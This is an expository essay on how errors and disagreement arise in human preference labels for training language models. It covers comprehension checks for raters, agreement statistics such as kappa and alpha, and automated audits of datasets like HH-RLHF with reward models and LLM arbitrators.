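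### Kindness or confusion

Experimental economists have worked for decades on a similar problem, in which a misunderstanding and a value lead to the same recorded choice. In a public-goods game, each player can keep money or put it into a common pot. James Andreoni's 1995 paper *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* used groups of five. A token was worth one cent to a player who kept it, or half a cent to each of the five players if it went into the pot. Contributing a token therefore cost the player half a cent and gave the other four two cents in total. Someone who cares only about their own money should contribute nothing, yet people usually contribute a good deal. They may do so out of kindness, or because they haven't worked out that contributing costs them money.

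In one condition, Andreoni removed the reason to be kind by giving players fixed prizes according to how their earnings ranked in the group. Contributing couldn't make the group richer and only hurt the contributor's own rank, so anyone who still contributed was presumably confused. In another condition, players saw their ranks but earned money in the usual way, and Andreoni counted the additional cooperation there as kindness. On average, about three-quarters of players cooperated, and roughly half of those seemed confused.

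In 2002 Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban grouped each player with computers instead of other people. The players knew that their actions wouldn't affect what the computers contributed. Nobody could benefit from a player's generosity, but players still contributed about half as much as those in groups of humans.

In 2016, Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West again had people play with computers, this time to examine a popular way of sorting people by their values. Economists call players who give more when others give more "conditional cooperators", and players who give nothing "free riders". Half of the 72 people playing with computers behaved as conditional cooperators and about a fifth as free riders, much as people do with human partners. The study also found that the standard control questions, in which players work out example payoffs, don't guarantee that players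 understand the game.

There are good replies to all this. Andreoni himself emphasized the other half, the people who understood the game and cooperated anyway. People may also give to a computer out of habits formed with other people, without any false belief about the money, so the computer games would overstate confusion. Games with prizes for rank could understate it, because competition makes players look harder at what each token earns. A player asked which choice earns the most may think of the group's earnings, and so misread the comprehension question rather than the game.

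The result on control questions is the most worrying for preference data. Players could calculate a payoff in an example and still not see what it meant for their own choice. Similarly, a rater could correctly report that the user had mentioned a video game without connecting this to the question about the king.

A developer could also run an experiment with the computer game cases, showing half the raters, chosen at random, a line above the user's last message that says the user is playing a video game. Suppose 35% of the raters who don't see the line prefer the refusal, compared with 15% of those who do. The missing fact then explains about 20 percentage points, and most of the remaining 15 are probably genuine disagreement. The developer doesn't have to test raters or drop any of them. However, the result doesn't identify which labels are wrong, and the added line may signal which answer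 the developer expects.

### A check for the video game

To find individual misreadings, the developer has to ask each rater about the case. For the medieval game, the developer could ask, "When the user asks how to poison the king, what are they trying to do?"

- Get further in a video game
- Work out a scene for a novel
- Hurt a real person
- Prepare a history lesson

This question works better than asking whether the user mentioned a video game, which gives the answer away. It also asks about the purpose of the last message, so a rater has to connect that message with the opening one. The wrong options are readings that a rater who skimmed might have, though only mistaking the attack for a real one is likely to have changed the label.

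A second question could cover the response, for example "What does response A tell the user to put in the goblet?" The right answer is the contents of a vial, and A doesn't identify those contents. A rater who thinks A names a real poison would get this wrong even if they know about the game.

The careful reader who objects to poisoning plots in games and the skimmer both prefer the refusal, but the careful reader answers both questions correctly and the skimmer gets the first one wrong.

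The questions should also have a "can't tell" option that raters can use without a penalty, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for ratings.

### Allowing for guesses

Without such an option, some people who didn't understand will pick the right answer by luck. Let $u$ be the share of raters who didn't understand, $k$ the number of options, and $w$ the share who answered wrongly. If everyone who understood answers correctly and everyone else guesses evenly, then

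$$w = u\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad u = \frac{k}{k-1}\,w$$

If a question has four options and 12% of raters answer it wrong, $u$ is 16%. The other 4% of raters guessed right, so they look as though they understood. They make up about one in 22 of the raters who passed.

Both assumptions can be wrong. Raters who understood sometimes click the wrong box. If 5% of them do, the same 12% error rate means that only 10% of raters didn't understand, since 75% of that 10% plus 5% of the other 90% is 12%.

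The assumption about guessing is a bigger problem, because a rater with a false belief doesn't guess. Someone who is sure that the user is planning a murder will choose "Hurt a real person" every time. The spread of wrong answers helps separate false beliefs from guesses. If raters were guessing evenly, each wrong option would get 4%. Suppose instead that 10% of raters choose the real attack, 1% the novel and 1% the history lesson. If the last two are all guesses, about 1% also guessed the real attack and 1% guessed the right answer, so about 4% of raters guessed in total. The other 9% who chose the real attack sincerely believed in it. About 13% of raters therefore didn't understand the case, and most of them misread it in the same way.

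Weak wrong options cause the opposite error, where the formula would undercount the people who didn't understand. Some of QuALITY's catch questions had three clearly improbable options, so a worker could find the answer without reading anything.

### What checks do to the labels

A check can alter the judgment it is meant to examine. If the question about the king comes before the comparison, the rater learns from it that the user's purpose matters, and a rater who skimmed may scroll back up and find the game. That helps if the developer only wants a good label for this case, but it makes any estimate of how often raters misread cases without such a question unreliable.

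Asking afterwards avoids this. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used this order for a different kind of help. Annotators compared two messages that an AI agent might send, looking for leaks of private information. They saw an AI-written summary of which information appeared in each message only after submitting their labels and reasons, and could then revise their answers. The summary made no judgment about privacy. This lets people correct an oversight without steering their first verdict. However, the annotators never saw the records that the agent had worked from, so they mostly noticed an omission from one message when the other message included the missing information.

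The same order would work for the king example. The rater picks a response and then answers the question. If the answer is wrong, the rater sees the opening message again and can choose again, and the dataset keeps both labels. A rater who switches from B to A had probably chosen B because of the misreading. The switch doesn't quite prove this, since some people will change their answer only because they think they're expected to.

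Checks also take time. In the study of delivery routes, people who learned a particular way of comparing took about twice as long as people who didn't, and the researchers paid them $7.50 instead of $3.75. A single question adds far less time, but raters with a fixed time per task would still have less left for reading. A developer could attach questions to a random sample of cases. If raters can't predict which cases will have questions, they have a reason to read every case carefully.

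Dropping the people who fail has the side effect that is hardest to notice. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues surveyed their subjects on the rules of the delivery game, with questions such as what happens when the van hits a sheep (the episode ends with a penalty). In two of the experiments they excluded anyone who scored below 3.5 out of 6, a threshold they chose by looking at the distribution of scores. They also excluded anyone who ever preferred a route that ended in the worst possible outcome to one that didn't. Together, these rules removed 19 of 49 people in one experiment and 33 of 60 in the other.

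In the first experiment, the researchers removed 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from one training group, but only 1 of 11 from the other. They had assigned people to groups at random, but removing such different shares of each group may have left the groups no longer comparable. With numbers this small, some of the difference could be chance. In the second experiment, they couldn't find a tenth person who could pass in one of the groups, so they settled for nine in each.

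Raters who fail a comprehension check may have different values from those who pass. Raters who have never played a video game might be more likely to miss what the medieval user is doing, and they might also be warier of violent content. Dropping them would remove some misreadings, but the remaining raters would be more relaxed about violence than the public is. The data would look cleaner, and the developer could easily miss the shift.

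Replacing individual answers does less damage than removing people. When a QuALITY worker disagreed with a question writer on at least 40% of the questions about an article, Pang and colleagues assumed that the worker might have misunderstood something crucial and reposted the article to replace those answers. They excluded workers only for low accuracy over a whole round. Anyone can supply the replacement for a reading question, since the right answer is the same for everyone, but a replacement for a preference has to come from the same rater.

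## What disagreement between raters reveals

Few datasets record what a rater believed about a case, but some record whether two raters chose the same response. Developers often treat the rate of agreement as a measure of label quality. Disagreement alone doesn't show that a rater misread the case, because raters can disagree for many other reasons.

### Agreement in Anthropic's data

Much of the evidence comes from the comparisons that Bai, Jones and colleagues collected for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Anthropic's researchers judged about 320 of these comparisons themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

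Bai and colleagues called the agreement they measured poor compared with similar projects. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 73% of the time, and that a separate group who produced none of the training data agreed 77% of the time. But OpenAI had screened its raters for agreement with its researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75% according to Coyne, while Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. InstructGPT's higher figures may therefore have little to do with how well its raters read the cases.

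Later attempts to re-label Anthropic's data found lower agreement. The raters whose mouse movements de Langis and colleagues tracked matched the stored labels 59% of the time, and the people in the swapped-choice experiment matched them 56% of the time. In all three comparisons, the original crowdworkers had also written the user's side of the chats, so they knew what they meant by an ambiguous request, while later raters had to guess. In some of the mismatches, the second rater may therefore have been the one who misread the case.

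Raw percentages also depend on how often raters would agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. With two equally common options, $p_e$ is 0.5, so 63% agreement gives a kappa of 0.26. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

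$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the labels were shuffled among the cases. Alpha can handle rating scales, where a one-point difference is less serious than a four-point difference. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend alpha when there are several raters and not all of them see every case.

Correcting for chance agreement can also give odd results. In one check for *PairPref*, one rater accepted all 200 pairs of replies and another accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but their kappa was 0, because anyone who accepted every pair would agree with the second rater that often. Neither number shows whether these two raters would notice a bad pair. Likewise, if one chat in 200 is set in a video game, agreement on almost all the others tells us very little about that chat.

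### What 63% allows

Suppose two raters have identical values, and each independently picks the wrong response with probability $e$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.63$$

This rearranges to $(1-2e)^2 = 0.26$, which gives $e \approx 24.5\%$. About a quarter of the labels would be wrong.

That isn't an estimate of how often raters misread cases. For a start, $e$ includes stray clicks and random picks. Raters also don't have identical values. Let $g$ be the share of comparisons on which the two would prefer the same response if both understood the case. Then

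$$P(\text{agree}) = g\big[(1-e)^2+e^2\big] + (1-g)\,2e(1-e)$$

The last term accounts for two people with opposite preferences, who will agree if exactly one of them makes a mistake. If $g$ is 80%, then 63% agreement implies an error rate of only 17%. If $g$ is 63%, the same agreement could occur without any mistakes.

In this model, the rate of independent errors is at most 24.5%. (If the two raters make errors at different rates, this limit applies to their average. Crowdworkers could be wrong 37% of the time if the researchers never were.) Shared misreadings can push the total error rate higher without reducing agreement. Suppose all raters miss the same message in a tenth of cases and so lean towards the wrong response, and they still make independent errors at the 24.5% rate. They would still agree 63% of the time, but about 30% of their labels would be wrong.

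| Same preference if both understood | Cases everyone misreads alike | Independent errors | Agreement | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 24.5% | 63% | 24.5% |
| 80% | 0% | 17% | 63% | 17% |
| 63% | 0% | 0% | 63% | 0% |
| 100% | 10% | 24.5% | 63% | 30% |

The agreement rate can't tell a developer which row describes the data.

### Reading the disputed cases

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined comparisons that divided raters to work out why they disagreed. They used two datasets with several raters per comparison, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They selected comparisons where raters preferred different responses, leaving out those where nobody had more than a slight preference. The selected comparisons made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

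The researchers developed ten categories of causes from 100 disputed comparisons in each dataset. Three of the researchers then sorted 50 new comparisons from each dataset. They could assign several causes to one comparison, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt allows several valid interpretations | 20% | 22% |
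| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Invented facts, garbled text and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

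Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes, not from raters' errors. They have good evidence against the usual view that disagreement is random noise, but much weaker evidence about misreadings. The "errors" in their table are the model's mistakes, and the table has no category for raters' mistakes. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses are 356 and 53 words long. One rater might prefer short answers, while another might have stopped reading the long one before it got to the point, but both cases would look like a disagreement about length.

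In another of the paper's examples, which is very close to the medieval game, a user asks what concepts to include in a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response refuses and the other answers enthusiastically. A rater who objects to such games and a rater who overlooked the word "game" would both prefer the refusal, and the taxonomy puts them in the same category.

The researchers also didn't fully agree with one another about the causes. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2, which is decent for such a fuzzy task but low enough that the tables of causes could have been quite different.

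Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for raters' mistakes in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*. Three members of their lab re-labelled 160 comparisons from Anthropic's data and noted their reasons. Among the comparisons with low agreement, they attributed 37% to different thresholds for how bad a flaw has to be, 29% to different criteria, and 28% to subjective questions or missing context. In another 4%, both responses were wrong or irrelevant. Only 2% came from a mistake in the original label.

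That 2% says little about how common mistakes are, because of how the researchers selected the comparisons. When a stored label is plainly wrong, three careful readers will usually agree that it's wrong, and the comparison then doesn't count as one with low agreement. (The three did outvote the stored label on a quarter of all 160 comparisons, though not every one of those labels is necessarily an error.)

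Yeh and colleagues' main example of a mistake is debatable. A user says board games are a great idea for a date and asks for "any others". The stored label marks a response that offers to invent a custom board game as better than one that suggests dancing, hiking and cooking. The researchers think the label is clearly wrong, partly because the winning response doesn't recommend anything. But the person who chose that response had typed the question, and may have meant other board games.

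Some evidence suggests that people can understand these chats well enough. For *Value Imprint* (2024), five researchers used a shared list of definitions to identify the human values in 200 preferences from Anthropic's data. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.85, far above the usual figures for choosing the better response. This suggests that much of the usual disagreement is about what makes a response better, not about what it says. However, the five had practiced together and discussed their differences, and crowdworkers don't have that training or time.

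### The case, the rater or the form

If some chats are simply confusing, raters should disagree about them however the developer phrases the question. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this on 720 comparisons from Anthropic's data. Their raters were 33 people from a graduate course. Two of them judged each case, both using two formats at different times. In one format, they scored single responses from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses and could choose A, B or neither.

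In the comparison format, the two raters gave the same answer 59% of the time. In another 22% of cases only one of them had a preference, and in the remaining 19% they chose opposite winners. Since 20% of all answers were "neither", both raters must have had no preference in about 9% of cases. If everyone without a preference had picked at random, agreement would have been about 65%, close to Anthropic's 63%. A good part of the disagreement in two-option data may therefore come from people who saw little difference and had to pick something.

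The cases that divided people in one format mostly didn't divide them in the other. The amounts of disagreement in the two formats had a correlation of only 0.2, and the overlap between the most disputed cases was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few cases are ambiguous for everyone, and that disagreement depends largely on the task format and the raters. Language models used as raters tended to agree with each other more than the humans did, which the researchers suspect reflects a lack of diversity.

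People's choices matched those implied by their own earlier or later scores only 60% of the time. But nobody did the same format twice, so some of the changes that the paper attributes to the format might also have happened if people had repeated the same one.

### Different ideas of "helpful"

Some raters disagree only because they mean different things by "helpful". Ghafouri and colleagues say it could mean informative, emotionally supportive, or actionable. Suppose a user writes that their dog has died and asks how long grief lasts. One response summarizes research, one offers sympathy, and one suggests things to do this week. Three raters who agree about what the user needs most could still each pick a different response, because each was looking for a different quality.

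Raters who disagree because they interpret a word differently haven't misread the case. They may have misunderstood the instructions, if the instructions define the word, but Bai and colleagues deliberately left its meaning open. A model can adapt to users with different values, but if raters merely interpret a word differently, it makes more sense for the developer to fix the form.

*BeaverTails* (2023) shows that clearer criteria can reduce disagreement. Its researchers and their 70 crowdworkers disagreed about what makes a response harmless, for instance whether a factually wrong answer can count, or how a model should discuss gun control. The researchers decided their criteria were too simple and revised them. Agreement in quality tests then rose by about 15%, though some of that rise may have come from crowdworkers learning to give the researchers' answers.

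### Asking the same person again

A rater's values and idea of "helpful" shouldn't change much in a few days, so they should explain little of the disagreement when the same person answers twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had originally called that response much better and 59% when they had called it only slightly better. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a study in which people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If people contradict themselves this often, two people with the same values will also disagree fairly often.

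Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in individual people's ratings in two public datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, they score how harmful a request is, from 0 to 100. The researchers paired similar items scored by the same person and counted a gap of at least 15 points as inconsistent. They found inconsistent scores in 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms. For the median rater, the rates were 56% and 37%.

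The PRISM figures need care. An appendix gives a different rate, 55% among 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, without explaining the difference. In 70 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, the prompts were identical but the responses weren't, so the rater may have had a good reason to score them differently.

The 44 cases described earlier, in which the prompt, response and model were all identical, are much better evidence. The 4 measurement failures include the echoed prompt that got a 1 and a 47, and another echo that one rater scored 91 and 50. Some of the 25 "non-attitudes" could also be misreadings. One rater gave an 89 and later a 15 to an accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache (a box people hide for others to find by GPS). The researchers saw no basis for a preference that could explain the gap, but misreading the explanation once would produce the same two scores.

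PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so the researchers chose seven pairs of similar requests. They judged that both versions asked for the same thing in three pairs, yet 17% of raters' scores for these pairs differed by more than 30 points between versions. In one pair, the first version asked how to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and the second asked how to maximize power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdowns. One person scored the first 100 and the second 0.

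Ghafouri and colleagues think the rater made up this preference in response to the wording, but the rater could equally have misread the request. Someone who knows little about reactors might take the second request for a question about generating electricity efficiently. The average score was also lower for the second version (65, compared with 80), so other raters seem to have responded similarly. Asking raters what would happen if someone followed the plan would help separate the two explanations.

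In each of the other four pairs, one request was meant to be more harmful, but raters scored it at least 15 points less harmful 8% of the time. One rater scored a story about children tormenting a cat at 100 and a more graphic version at 6. The researchers think no coherent set of values could produce those two scores, though they concede that the rater may have been confused about the scale.

### The 18.6%

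Their most striking result is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. For this they used a different measure of consistency. For each rater $a$ and theme $t$, such as privacy or self-harm, they calculated

$$\text{Inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}^{\text{rand}}_{a}(t)]}$$

A rater's inconsistency on a theme is the variance of their scores within that theme divided by the variance expected from the same number of their scores drawn at random. Raters with below-median inconsistency scored requests as 13 points more harmful on average than the other raters, and the correlation between inconsistency and harm scores was −0.65. So the inconsistency doesn't look like random noise that cancels out.

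The 18.6% figure probably overstates the effect of filtering out less consistent raters. In the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per request and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict for 17 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it for 11. The total, 28, would be 18.6% of about 150 requests. If the figure is that sum, removing the less consistent raters flipped only about 11% of verdicts.

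A larger problem is that the measure can penalize careful reading. Suppose a theme contains both a real plot to poison someone and a poisoning in a video game. A rater who notices the difference might score them 100 and 5, while a rater who misses the game scores both 100. The second rater's scores vary less within the theme, so that rater looks more consistent. That rater also gives higher harm scores, so a difference in reading could produce some of the correlation. It's unclear how often PluriHarms contains such pairs, but a developer who filtered by this measure could keep the raters who skim. The researchers say that nobody yet knows whether filtering improves a reward model.

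### Other explanations, and a blind spot

Ghafouri and colleagues answer the objection that better noise models could absorb these inconsistencies, for example by giving each rater an error rate. They reply that a missing preference and a preference that depends on wording need different treatment, and that noise models handle poorly any errors that lean towards calling things harmless. They make a similar point against the view that errors average out in large datasets. The point holds for systematic errors in general, but their evidence that these errors lean towards "harmless" comes from the measure that can penalize careful readers.

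The researchers report that the contradictions persist among raters who pass attention checks, and that they vary with wording and content. This counts against inattention as the only explanation, but not against misreading, which also depends on wording and content. The researchers also say that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project, in response to the complaint that repeat tests cost too much.

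The researchers think safety training and personalization will still need human judgment, though some developers might expect human ratings to matter less as models learn more from tasks with checkable answers. The researchers also concede that it's unclear how common these problems are elsewhere and how much they affect trained models.

Repeat tests can miss consistent misreadings, since anyone who skims long chats or takes "table a motion" in the wrong sense will probably do so again. These raters then appear to have firm, genuine preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for raters who always use an unusual meaning of "helpful", and recommend interviews and comparisons between groups.

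Having the same person judge a case twice is better than comparing raters for catching misreadings that come and go, for instance with tiredness. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that research on disagreement has concentrated on who raters are and neglected such temporary states. But raters who are consistent with themselves can still disagree a great deal with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, and nobody's rating changed by more than one point when they saw a pair again. Agreement between raters, measured by alpha, was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for form.

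### Noise or signal

Many methods treat disagreement as noise around one correct label. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) proposes one that estimates how reliable each rater is and infers the true label. Xu and Jurgens trace the idea to a 1979 algorithm by Dawid and Skene. Roughly, it estimates the true labels, uses them to estimate each rater's errors, gives the better raters more weight, and repeats. This works well when raters make mistakes independently. But if most raters skim long chats, it will label the refusal correct and rate the one person who noticed the game as unreliable.

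Counting dissenters has a similar weakness. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) uses only cases with at least four raters, because a lone dissenter among three may have clicked the wrong button. It cites an estimate that two random mistakes might be 100 times less likely than one. With four raters, that estimate holds only if each rater errs less than 1% of the time. If each has a 20% chance of overlooking the game, exactly one will overlook it in 41% of cases and exactly two in 15%, so a second dissenter is far from proof of genuine disagreement.

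Pluralists think that developers should stop trying to remove disagreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) argues that experts can disagree for good reasons, as when mental health specialists judged AI responses differently because their clinical philosophies differed. An average of their scores may represent no one's view. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that even methods designed for diverse raters can go wrong if they finally select a single winner, since several responses may be acceptable. Xu and Jurgens point out that majority votes tend to drown out the views of minority groups.

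Keeping differing labels can also protect correct readings. Xu and Jurgens describe research in which members of a community labeled gang-related language differently from academics. If the academics outnumber the insiders, a majority vote may discard the labels of the only people who understood the text. High agreement between raters wouldn't rule out such a mistake. Kraus and Kroll recount a UCLA project that classified television violence with high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

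A dissenting label can also be a mistake. Kraus and Kroll, who want to preserve disagreement on subjective questions, warn that such data contains ordinary errors too. A model that learns each rater's tastes separately could wrongly learn that the rater who skimmed dislikes violent games, when they would have chosen response A if they had seen the first message. Keeping every rater's label doesn't fix this, but it does let the developer go back to that rater.

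## Audits of finished preference datasets

The raters have usually left by the time anyone audits a dataset, so the auditor can't ask whether they missed a detail. The auditor has only the conversation, the two responses and the label, and so looks for labels that another judge would reverse. That judge may be an expert, a group of reward models, an AI critic, or a model that has seen how raters labeled similar cases.

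### Reading the labels again

Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, reported one of the highest error rates. They used GPT-4o to find the mathematical questions in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons, and drew 50 at random. Three annotators checked the responses the original raters had chosen and found that over 40% were inaccurate.

The annotators marked an example as incorrect if the chosen response was inaccurate, even if the rejected one was worse, so the figure of over 40% is not the share of labels that were wrong. In one of the published examples, a user asks for the square root of 9. The chosen response is "Is that 3.16" and the rejected one is "3", so the label is plainly wrong. In another, a user asks for $z$ if $23z + 3 = 10$. The chosen response gives 0.7 and the rejected one gives 2.6. The right answer is about 0.3, so the chosen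 response is arguably the better of two bad answers. The sample covers only mathematics, and it is small enough that a true rate of 30% or 50% would fit it.

Some comparisons have no good label because both responses are bad. Yeh and colleagues agreed on a number of such cases when they re-labelled some of the same dataset. Both responses made harmful suggestions in 39% of these cases, and both were false or irrelevant in 36%. The original form had no "both are bad" option, so raters had to pick one. Góral and colleagues note that Meta avoided this problem for Llama 3.1 by letting annotators write their own answer when they liked neither response.

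### Reward models and critics

Expert reading is slow, so researchers have looked for ways to automate it. In 2024 Wang and colleagues proposed one in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained several reward models on a dataset and then used them to check its labels. For each label, they averaged the models' reward gap:

$$\text{gap} = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)$$

A negative gap means that the models prefer the response the rater rejected. Wang and colleagues found many such labels.

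This method finds labels that don't fit the pattern in the rest of the dataset, so it can't find a misreading that most raters share, and it may flag the label from the one rater who noticed the video game. Algorithms that weight raters by their reliability have the same weakness.

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets by training the same model on each cleaned version. The most reliable method used six public reward models and deleted a comparison if most of them disagreed with its label. Flipping those labels instead worked less well. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave the trained models' responses.

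| Dataset | Uncleaned | Disputed labels deleted | Disputed labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

To see why, Yeh and Li read 50 of the disputed comparisons in HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Swapping the winner and loser doesn't fix a comparison like that. Some of the disputed labels were correct, so flipping them created new errors.

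But better training results don't prove that the deleted labels were wrong. One of the 13 methods ignored the labels and kept the 6,000 most complex prompts. On HH-RLHF, the resulting model did at least as well as the model trained on uncleaned data in 76% of comparisons, compared with 70.5% for the method that deleted disputed labels. Yeh and Li acknowledge that without known right answers, they can't tell how many good labels each method removes.

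Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimated how much each label affects a reward model's performance. They used these estimates to detect common rater biases and to help raters judge more like experts.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used reward gaps to audit AI labels. GPT-4o labeled the comparisons, a reward model trained on those labels picked out the doubtful ones, and humans relabeled them. With human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. Accuracy here means agreement with the dataset's human labels, so the method can't find errors in those labels. Yet a model trained on the resulting labels beat its starting point 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for a model trained on all the human labels. The researchers suspect that noise in the human labels explains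 the difference, although the judge was also an AI model.

OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) was an AI critic, a model that explains what is wrong with an answer. It was a version of GPT-4 trained mainly to find bugs in code. It found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called flawless, but it also reported problems that didn't exist. Like Góral and colleagues' annotators, it looked for errors in single answers. Such errors don't necessarily mean that a preference label is wrong, because a flawed answer can still be the better of two.

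### Neighbors and an arbitrator

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, checked the label on each of the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF against the labels of similar cases. Their method approximates the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among contributors.

For each comparison, they first found the 15 others with the most similar prompts. A language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then read the conversation with the two responses as numbered options, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to the rater's choice. Next they put one of the neighbors in front, together with its label, and measured the probability again. For comparison $i$ and neighbor $j$, the shift is

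$$\Delta_{i,j} = \log P(y_i \mid x_j, y_j, x_i) - \log P(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $x$ is a conversation with its two options and $y$ is the option the rater chose. If the probability falls from 60% to 30%, the shift is $\log 0.5$, or about −0.69. Seeing how someone judged a similar case has made this label look less plausible.

The researchers averaged the 15 shifts for each comparison. Because shifts are larger on some topics than on others, they measured how many standard deviations this average was from the averages of the comparison's neighbors. They flagged the 8,500 comparisons (about 5% of the dataset) with the most extreme results in either direction.

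A very low score means that the model rated the label as plausible until it was given similar cases. A very high score usually means that the model rated the label as implausible from the start, and as slightly less implausible after it was given the examples. The method's main advantage is that it catches errors among the low-scoring labels, where simpler filters that check one comparison at a time missed over 99% of them.

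An arbitrator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged each flagged comparison alongside a "twin", the neighbor that had lowered the label's probability the most. It was instructed to work out what each user wanted, assess each label separately, and report a contradiction only if at least one label was objectively wrong, not if it was a close call. It also had to say which record had the better label, if either did.

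In one flagged comparison from the dataset's test set, a user who has had a few drinks asks whether they can drive. The label prefers a response that suggests trying to drive as a test over one that recommends a bus or an Uber. In the comparison paired with it, a user wants help cheating their way out of a drunk-driving charge, and the label prefers a refusal. Gemini marked the first label as wrong.

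This procedure could go wrong in the case of the medieval game. Suppose the nearest neighbors are requests for help with real poisonings, and the refusal won in each. The skimmer's label would match them, while the label from the rater who noticed the game would contradict them. The arbitrator could still keep that second label if it noticed the game too. But its instructions also tell it not to excuse a contradiction on the grounds that one conversation has more turns, and here the game is in the extra turns.

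### How many labels the arbitrator rejected

Gemini found the flagged label at fault in 32.4% of the training comparisons it judged, versus 14.9% for randomly chosen comparisons, which also came with their most contradictory neighbor. In the test data, the rates were 31.5% for flagged labels and 18.4% for random ones. Checking flagged labels instead of random ones therefore roughly doubles the chance of finding a bad label.

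The random rate is the better guide to the whole dataset, but it isn't very stable. It was 19.7% in a separate run on 350 random training comparisons. Even at 14.9%, Gemini would reject about 24,000 of the 160,800 labels. The audit found 3,873, including faulty neighbors, so it probably missed about five-sixths of the labels that Gemini would call wrong.

Song and colleagues had two other models, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8, judge the flagged test pairs. Any two of the three arbitrators agreed on 60% to 68% of the pairs, and all three agreed on 48%. Gemini found a contradiction in 38.4% of pairs, Llama in 35.0% and Claude in 25.2%. Two arbitrators deciding at random at those rates would agree on 53% to 57% of pairs, so the agreement isn't much better than chance.

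The researchers attribute the disagreement mainly to how strict each arbitrator is, but Gemini and Claude must also disagree about which labels are wrong. If they had ranked the pairs in the same order and differed only in strictness, they would have agreed on about 87% of them. Gemini is fairly consistent, repeating its verdict on 91% of the training pairs it judged twice.

### Labels that training couldn't fit

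If the rejected labels contradict the rest of the data, they should be hard for a model to learn alongside the rest. Song and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3.5-9B with DPO on the full dataset and tracking how well it learned different groups of labels.

After 100 steps, the loss was nearly the same for a clean sample and for the labels Gemini had rejected. After 1,200 steps, it had fallen to 0.543 for the clean sample but risen to 0.955 for the rejected labels. (A model with no preference either way has a loss of 0.693.) Although the model was training on the rejected labels, it ranked the recorded winner higher in only 41% of those comparisons, compared with 71% of the clean ones.

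At step 100, before the losses separated, fitting a rejected label would have pushed the model against the direction of its next 500 steps in 56.7% of cases, compared with 37.0% for clean labels. The rate was 44.9% for labels that the method had flagged but Gemini had cleared, so Gemini's verdicts added information beyond the flags.

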